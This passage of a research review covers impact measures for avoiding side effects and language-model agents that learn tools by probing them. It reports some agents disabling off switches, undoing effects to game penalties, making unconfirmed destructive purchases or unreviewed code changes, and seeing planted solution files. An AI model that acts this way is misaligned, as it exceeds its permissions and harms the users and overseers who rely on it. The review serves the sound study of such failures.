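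Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact when the penalty is calculated. By the time it breaks, it would break whether or not the agent acted in the latest step. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, which simulates doing nothing from the state after the action and from the state after inaction, then compares the results. For `archive`, the rollout would have to cover 30 days, after which the folder is gone in only one of the two simulations. Turner's planning agents looked nine steps ahead, so with one step per day they would have missed the erasure. The 2018 formula by Krakovna and colleagues has no fixed time limit but gives later effects less weight.

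*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem that rollouts don't solve. An agent has to open a door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts the broken vase as soon as the agent opens the door, so the agent is penalised then, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase would break by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty.

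They therefore recommend comparing with inaction from the start, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. I think this reopens the problem of offsetting. Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both bring the world closer to how it would have been without the agent. Closing the door is helpful and putting the vase back is harmful because of what people wanted, which the measure doesn't include.

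The same 2020 paper offers a reason to care about side effects in the first place, which is that someone may want the agent to do another task later in the same environment. The agent receives an extra reward for remaining able to do such tasks:

extra reward = *β* × *D*(*s*) × Σ *F*(*i*) × *γ*^max(*n*ᵢ, *n*ᵢ′)

Each possible future task *i* is to reach a particular goal state, and *F*(*i*) is the probability that task *i* comes next. The agent would need *n*ᵢ steps to reach that goal from its current state and *n*ᵢ′ from the baseline. The discount *γ* is slightly below 1, and *D*(*s*) is 1 once the current task has ended and 1 − *γ* before that. This version of the formula is for worlds without chance.

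If the agent needs two steps to reach a goal and would have needed five from the baseline, it receives *γ*⁵, so it gains nothing by being ahead. If the customer would have eaten the sushi by default, a goal that needs the sushi can't be reached from the baseline. The term is then zero whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to take the dish. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in worlds without chance, the method creates no incentive to interfere. They also show that it gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability in these worlds, so its main contribution is a firmer justification.

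In the experiments, agents learned the extra reward while exploring. The table shows the average number of times per episode that an agent took the sushi or caused a side effect. The last two columns cover puzzles in which the agent collects coins and can get boxes permanently stuck.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
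| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

This time the researchers chose the highest *β* at which the agent still did its task or, for the neural network, earned at least 90% of the task reward. A designer could choose *β* this way without knowing the side effect. The exact method needed too much memory for a puzzle with three boxes. The neural-network version could handle that puzzle but still caused about one side effect per episode.

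### AUP in gridworlds

Turner tested AUP in five gridworlds. In four of them, the possible side effects were wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, and rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back. In the fifth, the agent could block a pallet that was already on its way to a person. Turner then changed one feature of AUP at a time.

| Version | Worlds in which it failed |
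|---|---|
| Full AUP, with stepwise inaction and rollouts | none |
| No penalty | crate, person, off switch |
| No rollouts | off switch |
| Starting-state baseline | off switch, pallet |
| Inaction baseline | vase |
| Penalty for losses only | off switch |

As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough. However, the full version had a perfect model of its world. The version without rollouts, which learned everything from experience, interfered with the off switch. When Turner raised *λ* above 1, this version never reached its main goal, because doing so ended the episode and removed its ability to pursue any auxiliary goal.

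### SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to simple rules about their neighbours. An agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Fragile green patterns lie around and between these targets, but the agent gets no points for leaving them alone. Some levels contain *spawners*, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

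The designers score side effects by letting the level run for 1,000 more steps after the agent finishes and comparing cell positions with those in a run where the agent did nothing. They intended this score for testing only, because training on it would amount to telling the agent what to avoid.

They also trained agents with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, and tested them on 100 levels of each type. Scores are fractions of the maximum possible, and a lower damage score is better.

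| Task | Penalty per cell | Task score | Damage to green cells | Change to yellow cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, no spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
| | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | – |
| | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | – |
| Remove patterns near spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without spawners, the penalty made the agent somewhat safer but worsened its performance. Near spawners, a moderate penalty made the agent destroy new yellow cells to return the level to its starting state, another case of interference. The largest penalty made the agent almost useless. On a third task, which only required finding the exit, even a penalty of 0.1 cut the success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage to green cells.

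*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while the researchers recorded what it saw. They trained a neural network to compress each view into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to maximise that number. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could do this before it started training with the penalty.

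| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easier levels | 28% | higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | similar |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% |

One goal with no obvious meaning worked surprisingly well. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. The agents in the table were tested on the same levels they had trained on. In a separate test with a new level every episode, AUP agents still caused fewer side effects than agents with no penalty. Agents with the simple penalty for changed cells did less damage than AUP agents in two of the tasks without spawners, but near spawners they usually earned no reward.

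### Work on language-model agents

Little of this research has carried over to language-model agents. By late 2026, apparently nobody had published a test of relative reachability, AUP or future tasks in its original form on a language-model agent with realistic tools. A likely reason, given in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), is that the measures require an observable state and so work only in fairly simple environments. Some recent agents still use the older design, such as the one in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), which has an AUP-like penalty and the stepwise baseline. However, it penalises only negative effects, and that variant failed Turner's off-switch test.

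The closest test on language models is by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They keep the form of AUP's penalty but replace the *Q* values with scores from other language models, which act as overseers:

penalty = Σ |*q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|

Each *q*ᵢ is one overseer's score for an action, and *a*₀ is a cautious default, such as a minimal code change. The weight on the penalty rises after a harmful action and falls after a harmless one. In tests on code repair and text adventure games, this kept the rate of harmful actions close to a chosen target, though performance usually dropped somewhat. The method doesn't require calculating which states are reachable, but the scores won't reflect an effect that no overseer notices. It also needs someone to report harm after it happens, or the weight will fall when it should rise.

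A penalty can also target one known kind of harm. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied agents that changed shared code without review to help each other. A penalty cut the share of this help that was harmful from 43.9% to 24.1%. Feedback about what had broken worked about as well, without making the agents less helpful.

Researchers more often measure side effects than penalise them, and Kovalenko and Redchych note that work on language-model agents has mostly dealt with evaluation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of 2,211 runs of email, calendar and ticket tasks by 11 models. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses records of an agent's behaviour to estimate its *empowerment*, or how much control it has over what happens next. Krakovna and colleagues had already explained that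 an impact measure penalising a fall in empowerment would miss some side effects, because an agent that destroys one option and gains another can have as much control as before.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns insuring agents' actions, also compares each action with doing nothing, but only for the parts of the world that a contract names, such as ledgers, databases and permissions. This is practical, but somebody again has to list those parts.

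Even a perfect measure of this type might overlook harm to other people. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP and future tasks protect the agent's own options. Suppose an agent archives a shared folder and could restore the folder and its links at any time. The agent has lost no options, so undiscounted relative reachability gives a penalty of zero, even if forty colleagues are locked out until the agent restores the folder.

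### What the agent has to learn first

An agent that uses an impact measure to avoid side effects still has to learn about its environment, because it needs values to put in the measure's formula. In the 2018 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent began by treating every state as unreachable from every other. It raised its estimate of whether one state could be reached from another only after making a move that revealed a path between them.

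In the file example, such an agent can't at first tell that deleting the file is destructive and switching the display is harmless. Whichever it tries first, it knows of no way back to the state it left, so it counts one lost state out of four, a penalty of 0.25. It has to switch the display and switch it back before its estimates become correct, at 0 for switching and 0.5 for deleting.

It is sensible for an agent to treat every action as irreversible until it finds a way to undo it. However, its estimates of reversibility only rise, so if a restore command worked during training but stops working after 30 days, the agent will keep counting deleted files as recoverable.

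Computing the baseline also requires knowing what would happen if the agent did nothing. In 2018 the researchers gave the agent a perfect simulator to predict this. In 2020 they let it learn this from experience and assume that nothing would change in any state where it hadn't yet tried waiting. An agent that made this assumption about `archive` would expect an archived folder to stay in storage forever, so the scheduled erasure would add nothing to the penalty.

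Now suppose the file has a backup the agent doesn't know about, and the delete command removes both. Other commands can delete either one separately, but only an administrator can restore the file from the backup. A full description has eight states, because the file exists or not, the backup exists or not, and the display has two settings. The agent can reach all eight before it runs the delete command, but only two afterwards.

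| What happens | Penalty in the agent's four-state model | Penalty in the full eight-state model |
|---|---|---|
| The file is lost | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The file and the backup are lost | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Only the backup is lost | 0 | 0.5 |

The penalty for the deletion is 0.5 whether or not the backup survives, so losing the backup adds nothing to it. A command that destroyed only the backup would get a penalty of zero, as if it were harmless. Raising *β* doesn't help, because any multiple of zero is zero.

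AUP has the same gap. If the agent's observations never show the backup, a random goal defined on those observations can't depend on it. The agent might still notice the loss indirectly if it affected something visible within the period the values cover, but a lost backup may have no visible effect until someone needs it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends AUP to worlds the agent can't fully see. Corrigible agents are ones that people can correct or shut down. In this theoretical proposal, the penalty depends on how much an action changes the agent's expectations about a set of auxiliary goals. The penalty can therefore include the possible loss of a backup the agent suspects exists, but there is still no penalty for losing one it has never considered, because its expectations don't change.

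### Whether the penalty discourages probes

The agent could discover the lost backup by deleting a file and checking the backups before and after. If it tries this on the real file, it receives a penalty of 0.5 × *β* and no reward for the task. The penalty is the same however much the agent learns. A planner that valued information could decide the test was worthwhile, but under its current model there is nothing to find out. An agent that could foresee how its model would change might even avoid the test, because learning about the backup would raise its penalty for each such deletion from 0.5 × *β* to 0.75 × *β*.

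The penalty gives the agent a good reason to experiment on test files instead of real ones. If it creates a test file, deletes it and can create an identical one, it has lost nothing that undiscounted relative reachability measures. But the test may be harmless because the test file lacks something a real file has. If the drive makes its backups overnight, a file created a minute ago has no backup to lose, so the probe won't show that deleting a file also deletes its backup.

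The measures described here did little to prevent harmful experiments during training. Turner's learner explored at random for the first 4,000 of its 6,000 episodes, and in SafeLife the penalty began only after 1.1 million steps. Turner and colleagues say that AUP can still make serious mistakes during training. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper likewise distinguishes impact measures, which remove the incentive for harmful behaviour, from safe exploration, which aims to limit harm during learning, so a designer who wants both has to combine them.

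Relative reachability doesn't penalise an agent for looking if that leaves the state unchanged, but Nayebi's version might. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a backup exists, and one auxiliary goal is worth 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent checks and finds the backup, its expected value for that goal rises from 0.5 to 1, although the drive hasn't changed. If the penalty includes such updates in expected value, it discourages the agent from finding out what it might damage.

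Sometimes looking removes options. Opening a message can send a read receipt, and some laboratory tests use up their sample. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, built 60 small puzzles in which an agent reads records and then travels back in time to change something, but can't change anything it has read about. In 15 of the puzzles, one record is worth reading even though reading it fixes a fact. For example, reading a registration list fixes a lantern's category, but the agent only needs to know the category, not change it, to send a friend to the right tent.

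In those 15 puzzles, the best strategy succeeds 90% of the time, while an agent that never reads succeeds 51% of the time. In 30 others, the agent should leave a particular record unread, and reading it first lowers the best possible success rate from 90% to 41%. Zhang didn't test an impact penalty, but one that counted only lost options would discourage reading in both groups. That would help the agent avoid the harmful records in the 30 puzzles but steer it away from records it needs in the 15.

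## Language-model agents that try out tools before using them

A language-model agent can keep what it learns about a tool as plain text. It calls the tool, reads the response and saves either a note or the response itself. A program then adds that text to the prompt in later tasks. The model's weights don't have to change, and a person can read and correct the notes.

The first systems of this kind rewrote documentation. DRAFT (2024) invents test queries for a tool, calls the tool with them and revises its description based on the results. Play2Prompt (2025) tries out calls to each tool until it has a set of working examples, then uses the remaining errors to improve the description. Hallinan and colleagues compare both systems to unit testing because both try each tool alone, outside any real task. EasyTool, which later studies often use for comparison, shortens existing documentation without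 calling the tool.

Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2025), in *Learning API Functionality from Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents*, gave their agents no documentation. The agents learned from recorded example calls and from their own attempts at practice tasks. In one attempt, a user wanted to reply to a colleague's email. The agent made up an email ID, 12345678, and got the response "Email not found". It then searched for the email, found the real ID and replied correctly.

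Patel and colleagues define success by the state a tool call produces, not by the tool's response, because a tool can return a success message after sending an email to the wrong person.

### Probing once and keeping the responses

Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Tool Probing*, had agents explore a set of tools once and reuse the results in every later task. They tested the method mainly on 800 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark in which agents operate simulated services. It has four steps:

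1. The model reads the documentation and proposes things to find out, such as prerequisites, state changes, errors and ways to recover from them. It pursues these in 80 short sessions, ten for each of eight domains. Every session starts from a fresh sandbox.
2. A program stores each call with its raw response and the model's short description of the conditions and effects it observed. This bank of records then stays fixed.
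3. Before each step of a real task, the program looks for records of the available tools that share words with the conversation. It shows the agent excerpts from at most three responses, up to 1,800 characters in total, with a warning that the values come from a sandbox.
4. The agent makes its next call. It has to get identifiers, such as a booking number, from the live environment.

Suppose the documentation lists `open(path)` and `read(handle)` but doesn't explain what a handle looks like. An agent might call `read` with the file's name, fail, and make the same mistake in the next task. A stored response from `open` would show it what a handle looks like.

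With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the method raised the share of tasks solved from 41.75% to 49.75%. The agent solved 121 tasks that it had failed without the method, and failed 58 that it had solved without it. The token counts below include the tokens used in preparation.

| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens, relative to plain tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tool calling | 41.75% | 1.00 |
| Lightweight Tool Probing | 49.75% | 1.09 |
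| EasyTool | 48.38% | 2.02 |
| Gecko/GATS (simulates calls before making them) | 48.38% | 5.21 |
| Play2Prompt | 46.13% | 2.31 |
| RSIAgent (explores, then verifies calls in every task) | 44.38% | 1.73 |
| Reflexion (reflects on a first attempt and tries again) | 35.88% | 2.17 |

The lead over EasyTool and Gecko/GATS is not statistically significant, so the main advantage over them is lower cost. The 8-point gain comes from a single run of each method. In three further pairs of runs with a newly built bank, the average gain was 6.3 points, with a 95% interval of 4.2 to 8.4. Gains were similar on 400 tasks that the researchers wrote later and kept sealed until the test. Two stronger models, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.5-397B, gained less on BFCL (4.5 and 1.6 points).

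To find out what caused the gain, Mao and colleagues changed the text the agent saw but kept its length and format the same.

| Text added at each step | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.0% |
| The stored calls without their responses | 36.4% |
| Records from other tools | 38.3% |
| The documentation again | 38.7% |
| The stored calls with their raw responses | 40.0% |
| An accurate summary of the same records | 40.2% |
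| Usage instructions based on the same records | 40.6% |

The responses matter, since the calls alone gave no benefit. Raw responses and careful rewrites did about equally well, though the rewrites required an extra pass over the bank. The method solved 43.3% in its normal format with its full allowance of text, so presentation and length also account for part of the gain.

When the model called functions at random instead of setting itself goals, the method kept 83% of its gain, and the remaining difference could be chance. So deliberately investigating state changes and prerequisites added little, if anything, to the score. Covering many tools mattered more. With half as many sessions, the method kept 55% of its gain when the sessions covered all eight domains, but only 14% when they covered four.

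The agent also never sees much of what the probes could reveal about side effects. The program uses the model's description of conditions and effects only to search the bank, and shows the agent the tool's response instead. It leaves out empty responses and error messages, so no excerpt shows a failed call. If the model archived a shared test folder and noticed that the link had stopped working, it could record this in the bank, but in a later task the agent would see only that `archive` had returned "success", or nothing if the response was in the wrong format. A later check of the link might also be in the bank, but as a record of a different tool.

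This design is sensible for learning formats, units and the order of calls. Showing the descriptions as well might help with side effects, although short notes that the model wrote while probing were less useful than raw records in one test. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, solved 35.7% of the 400 new tasks with the notes and 43.0% with the records.

### Three gaps between seeing a tool and using it correctly

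You can't tell from a failed task alone whether the agent lacked knowledge or had it but didn't use it. Mao and colleagues define three gaps to separate these cases, each concerning a particular fact about a tool, such as "archiving a folder breaks its links".

| Gap | Definition | Example with `archive` |
|---|---|---|
| *G*₁ | 1 − Pr(the agent investigates, given that it has seen the documentation) | It never tests what happens to links |
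| *G*₂ | 1 − Pr(it gets usable evidence, given that it investigates) | It archives a test folder that it forgot to share |
| *G*₃ | 1 − Pr(it uses the fact correctly, given evidence and an opportunity) | It knows that links break but archives a client's folder anyway |

Because the gaps compound, a gap of 20% at each of the three stages would leave only about half of the facts by the end (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). The gaps also need different remedies, because more probing doesn't help an agent that ignores evidence it already has. Earlier work cited by Mao and colleagues found that agents often do this.

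Mao and colleagues define these gaps but report no values for them. They use three increasingly strict scores to measure how much of each task the agent completed. The first is the share of the task's requirements for which a suitable call got a response without an error. The second also requires the call's arguments to meet the task's constraints, and the third requires each argument to be a fixed value or to come from an earlier response.

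Probing barely changed the three average scores. The first rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, the second from 78.8% to 79.7% and the third from 59.4% to 59.8%. The changes were much larger on tasks where probing changed the outcome. The second score rose by 16.5 points on tasks that went from failure to success and fell by 22.5 points on tasks that went from success to failure. In one task that probing fixed in a related experiment, the agent had been setting a travel budget to 15,400, the amount in pounds, when the tool expected dollars. With the stored responses, it first converted the amount to 22,000 dollars.

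### Rewriting the documentation after each attempt

Hallinan and colleagues' method, ToolObserver, learns from attempts at whole tasks. They tested it on OpaqueToolsBench, their benchmark for tools that are badly documented or too complex to document fully. It has three environments:

- *BFCL-Opaque* covers the first kind. It takes simple functions from BFCL, such as one that computes the area of a polygon, disguises their names and removes some or all of their documentation.
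- In *Chess*, the agent doesn't choose moves itself. Each turn, it picks one of several undocumented engines to move for it. One version has four engines, each strong in one phase of the game and random in the others. Another has three engines that differ only in strength.
- In *BrowseComp Domains*, the agent answers difficult research questions with nine search tools, each of which covers a different part of a document collection. A second version adds a tool that searches everything.

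In ToolObserver, an agent attempts tasks using the current tool descriptions, which can be blank at first. A second model, the editor, then reads the record of calls and responses and revises the descriptions, and the agent tries again.

For chess and search, where every task uses the same tools, the agent practises on training tasks. The editor reads the records in batches of ten, along with the correct answers or a score. It writes a set of descriptions for each batch, then merges the sets, keeping only claims that recur across batches. This guards against treating a coincidence as a rule, but it could also discard a rare side effect that appeared in only one batch.

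In BFCL-Opaque every task brings new tools, so the agent practises on the task itself for up to ten rounds. The editor sees only the responses, not the correct answer, and the process stops when the editor has nothing left to change. Even in the hardest version, the process took fewer than 3.5 rounds on average.

The method did best on these simple functions. With disguised names and no other documentation, GPT-5 completed 80% of the tasks using ToolObserver's descriptions and 44% using Play2Prompt's. When the agent had a description of each function but no list of parameters, it at first completed none of the tasks, because it kept calling the functions without arguments. ToolObserver raised the completion rate to 86%, compared with 95% with the full original documentation. Play2Prompt, which tests every tool in advance whether or not a task needs it, used 3.5 to 7.5 times as many tokens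 as ToolObserver.

GPT-5 did worse with the complex tools. The chess rows show the share of turns on which it chose the best engine, and the search rows show the share of correct answers.

| Test | True descriptions | No useful descriptions | ToolObserver | Play2Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, four specialist engines | 64.4% | 23.5% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Chess, three engines of different strength | 100% | 24.9% | 29.1% | 0.25% |
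| Search, nine tools | 22.5% | 18.1% | 21.9% | 17.9% |
| Search, nine tools and a general one | 27.8% | 21.8% | 22.1% | 15.8% |

ToolObserver closed most of the gap with nine search tools, but only about 5% of it when a general search tool was added. In chess, the agent chose the strongest of three engines 29.1% of the time, less than the one-third expected by chance. Hallinan and colleagues point out that the medium engine is good enough against weak opponents, and the agent's playing strength did rise from 1,572 to 1,756 Elo points, compared with 2,341 when it had true descriptions.

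The effect of calling a specialist chess engine depends on the state of the board. The opening engine plays strongly while at least 26 pieces besides the kings are on the board, and makes random legal moves once fewer remain. ToolObserver's final description recommends this engine for steadying bad or simplified positions, "especially endgames", where it moves at random. The description also advises against using the engine to press for an advantage from a balanced position.

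The descriptions of the other three engines are closer to the truth, but they all leave out both the random moves and the number of pieces. In the test with three engines, the editor described each one as having a distinct style, such as attacking or defensive play, but never wrote that one is simply stronger than the others.

These descriptions are fluent and specific, which makes their errors hard to spot. An engine's move looks normal whether the engine calculated it or picked it at random, so the editor has to infer the difference from how games develop. The trigger is the piece count, which the agent could have read off the board, but 200 practice positions weren't enough for the editor to find it. A learner that compared results at different piece counts might have done better.

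Even when GPT-5 was told exactly when each specialist plays well, it picked the right one on only 64.4% of turns, an example of the third gap. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and current models might infer and apply such rules better.

### Inferring effects from before-and-after states

Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, gave language models a tool's documentation and the state before and after a call, and asked them to write a *contract* for the tool. The contract lists the tool's preconditions, effects and risk level, and optionally an estimate of cost. It is a simple action model that a program can use to decide which tools to offer an agent next.

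The test used 100 synthetic tools, including calendar, email and file tools and many distractors. Babu and Iyer gave the models progressively more information about each tool and compared the models' contracts with the correct ones. The F1 scores below, averaged over several models, combine the share of listed items that are correct with the share of correct items that are listed. A perfect score is 1.

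| Information about the tool | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) | Risk level correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 63% |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 67% |
| The same, with input and output formats | 0.99 | 0.80 | 67% |
| The same, with short documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 67% |

With formats and documentation, the models got almost all the preconditions right but described the effects slightly less accurately than without them. Babu and Iyer give the example of a calendar search. Several models wrote that it produces a list of events, as documentation would suggest, but the benchmark's answer was an event identifier, which the next tool needs. Either answer is reasonable, so part of the apparent error is a difference in wording. Even with documentation, the models got the risk level wrong for a third of the tools.

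With both documentation and before-and-after records, the two best models each scored 1.00 on preconditions, and they scored 0.98 and 0.99 on effects. These scores can't be compared directly with the averages in the table. A fairer comparison uses contracts that a single model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote from different sources. At each of 283 steps in the benchmark's tasks, a program used the contracts to decide which tool to offer, and Babu and Iyer checked whether it was the right tool.

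| Source of the contracts | Steps with the right tool on offer |
|---|---|
| Documentation | 84.1% |
| Before-and-after records | 100% |
| Both | 100% |

When agents then carried out the tasks, they succeeded 98.0% of the time with contracts learned from both sources, 99.0% with the correct contracts, and 77.5% when they had to choose among all 100 tools.

So records of state changes beat documentation in this test, but the test favoured the records. They came mainly from successful runs of the benchmark's own tasks, with mocked tools that returned prepared results. The 283 steps also came from correct runs of those tasks, so the records probably contained the same changes used in the test. No agent chose these runs as experiments, and they included few failed calls, so they gave little direct evidence about what makes a tool fail. Babu and Iyer warn that real records may never show some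 of a tool's effects.

The contracts are also limited by their form. As with the Kinova robot, effects must come from a vocabulary that people wrote in advance, so a contract for `archive` could include the lost links only if someone had already thought to put them in the vocabulary. The contract also has no separate place for what a tool removes. The best contracts are therefore good evidence that models can identify effects in a state they are shown in full, which is much easier than finding effects in a state they must inspect with other tools.

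### Training models to try tools first

The methods above tell a model when to explore. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolMaster, a system that trains models to explore unprompted. A small model first imitates examples from a larger one. In each example, the larger model makes a few exploratory calls, then plans and completes the task, correcting itself after errors. The small model then practises on 800 further tasks with reinforcement learning, getting one point for following the required format and another for a correct final answer.

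In one task, the agent must work out how many more letters are in Lori Lyons's first name than in the first name of another woman's sibling. ToolMaster begins by testing the first-name extraction tool with the input "Lori Lyons". The tool returns "Lori", and ToolMaster goes on to solve the task. A rival model without a trial phase starts by looking for Lori Lyons's children, passes a parameter that doesn't exist, and eventually stops without solving the task.

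On StableToolBench, a benchmark of varied tool-use tasks, training raised the success rate of a model with about 7 billion parameters from 43.4% to 66.4%. The best rival training method reached 58.4%. The same pipeline without examples of trying tools and correcting errors reached 61.5%, so most of the gain came from training in general. When Gao and colleagues used just the imitation stage of training, removing only the trial phase lowered the success rate from 59.7% to 55.4%. On another benchmark, the gains were larger for tasks that involved tools unlike those in training.

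The trials carried little risk in the published examples, where the tools count letters, look up relatives, check email addresses or fetch film data. Testing such a tool on the real input does no damage, and the result may be useful for the task, as with "Lori". Testing `archive` the same way would be dangerous, and the reward does not penalize a trial that destroys data if the final answer is correct.

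Gao and colleagues warn that a model that tends to explore unknown tools may be unsafe with tools that modify data, and they recommend strict safeguards or a sandbox.

### Telling the model what a tool does

If an agent is told about a tool's side effect, nobody has to suffer the effect for the agent to learn about it, which is a clear advantage over trying the tool. For example, an agent shouldn't have to buy something to find out that the purchase is final. The October 2026 study by Kovalenko and Redchych tested how well small models learn to act on such information.

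One study uses a simulated office with 18 tools for email, calendars, contacts and tasks. Each tool is declared to have one of four effects: it only computes, it reads, it makes a change that someone can correct later, or it is destructive. Each tool is also marked for whether repeating a call matters. A program uses these declarations to check whether the agent follows three rules: it must get confirmation before a destructive call, must not repeat a call that would duplicate an action, and must read something before changing it.

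In most versions of the experiment, only the checking program had access to the declarations. The system prompt stated the rules, but the model had to work out which tools were destructive. In one version, Kovalenko and Redchych wrote each tool's effect into its description. They also renamed the tools in a third of the training examples from the office, to make the model less likely to associate asking for confirmation with particular names.

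In the office itself, the untrained model, with 4 billion parameters, solved about half of 498 test tasks and made 94 destructive calls without confirmation. After the first version of the training, it solved over 99% and broke none of the three rules. A harder test used an online shop with 17 tools that the model had never seen, where destructive calls place orders, cancel them or request refunds.

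| Model | Shop tasks solved (of 547) | Destructive calls without confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.4% | 7 |
| Trained, effects hidden | 82.6% | 24 |
| Trained, effects shown | 83.9% | 19 |
| Trained, effects hidden, with extra examples of declining unsuitable tools | 73.9% | 64 |

When the effects were shown, unconfirmed calls fell from 24 to 19, which could be chance. The untrained model made only 7. The share of purchases that the trained model made properly, after asking, rose from 32% to 50%. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that training had tied the habit of asking to the office tools. Across the versions of the training, the model paid without asking in at least 13 of 28 purchase tasks. In some cases it paid a second time when the simulated user objected to the wording of its answer.

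A true statement about a tool's effect is not enough if the model hasn't learned to act on it. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that training on more kinds of tools, or renaming every tool, might give better results. They studied models with at most 4 billion parameters, so larger models may follow such statements more reliably.

None of these models tried the shop's tools before using them, so the experiment doesn't compare declarations with trials. The closest comparisons are in the work on probing and contracts, where responses and state records helped more than documentation, but with questions such as what format an identifier has and which tool comes next. A trial answers such questions safely and with little effort. For irreversible effects, an accurate declaration is better than a trial. The shop's declarations were accurate because the researchers wrote them together with the tools,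 but an agent can't assume that the declarations for a tool it finds online are accurate.

### How the tests count side effects

Most of these methods improved scores, but the scores mainly reflect whether the agent completed the task or called the tool correctly. As with the robots, an agent can do both well without knowing a tool's side effects. Many functions in BFCL-Opaque only compute or fetch something, so they have few side effects to discover.

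A method can also raise scores without describing the tools more accurately. Hallinan and colleagues measured how close the learned descriptions were in meaning to the original documentation. In the version of BFCL-Opaque with disguised names and no other documentation, GPT-5's descriptions scored 0.44 with ToolObserver and 0.51 with Play2Prompt, yet the agent completed nearly twice as many tasks with the ToolObserver descriptions. Text similarity is a crude measure, but these scores give no evidence that the agent did better because its descriptions were more accurate.

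Measures of partial progress can also miss harm. In one BFCL task, a user wanted to buy shares but hadn't yet said how many. An agent using Play2Prompt's guidance ordered ten shares anyway and corrected the mistake later. It failed the task but received full marks on all three of Mao and colleagues' progress scores because it had eventually made every required call. They note that the scores don't capture every premature action.

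Some benchmarks check for unwanted changes. Kovalenko and Redchych fail any run that changes something outside the task's goal or breaks one of their three rules. Even so, the model trained with effects hidden solved more of the shop tasks than the untrained model, though it made over three times as many destructive calls without confirmation. Its gains on other tasks outweighed the new violations.

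AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone and web apps, also checks the final state for unintended changes. Lightweight Tool Probing raised success on it from 13.3% to 20.9%, which is some evidence that probing doesn't help agents finish tasks by causing more damage. Mao and colleagues don't report unintended changes separately, so the gain could come entirely from better-formed calls.

Checks of the final state also catch an agent's mistakes better than they catch a tool's own side effects. BFCL's checker, for example, compares the state of the simulated services after the agent's run with their state after a reference solution. If the reference solution uses `archive`, which breaks the folder's sharing links, an agent that also uses `archive` can pass without knowing about the links. To test that knowledge, the task would need another way to store the folder that keeps its links working,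 and a checker that fails the agent for breaking them.

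## Whether agents investigate enough and use what they find

An agent that breaks a folder's sharing links by archiving it may never have checked the links, or it may have seen that archiving breaks them and continued anyway. These failures match two of the gaps that Mao and colleagues defined but reported no values for. Other researchers have measured both failures, but mostly for information that would help the agent finish its task rather than information about side effects.

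### Overlooking a solution in plain sight

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) left complete solutions where agents would come across them. They put a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. In AppWorld, they added a command and wrote in its help text that it "returns the complete solution to this task". They then counted how often the agent saw the solution and how often it interacted with it, for example by opening the file.

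These are the results for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download:

| Benchmark | Saw the solution | Used it | Success without a planted solution | Success with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 43.1% |

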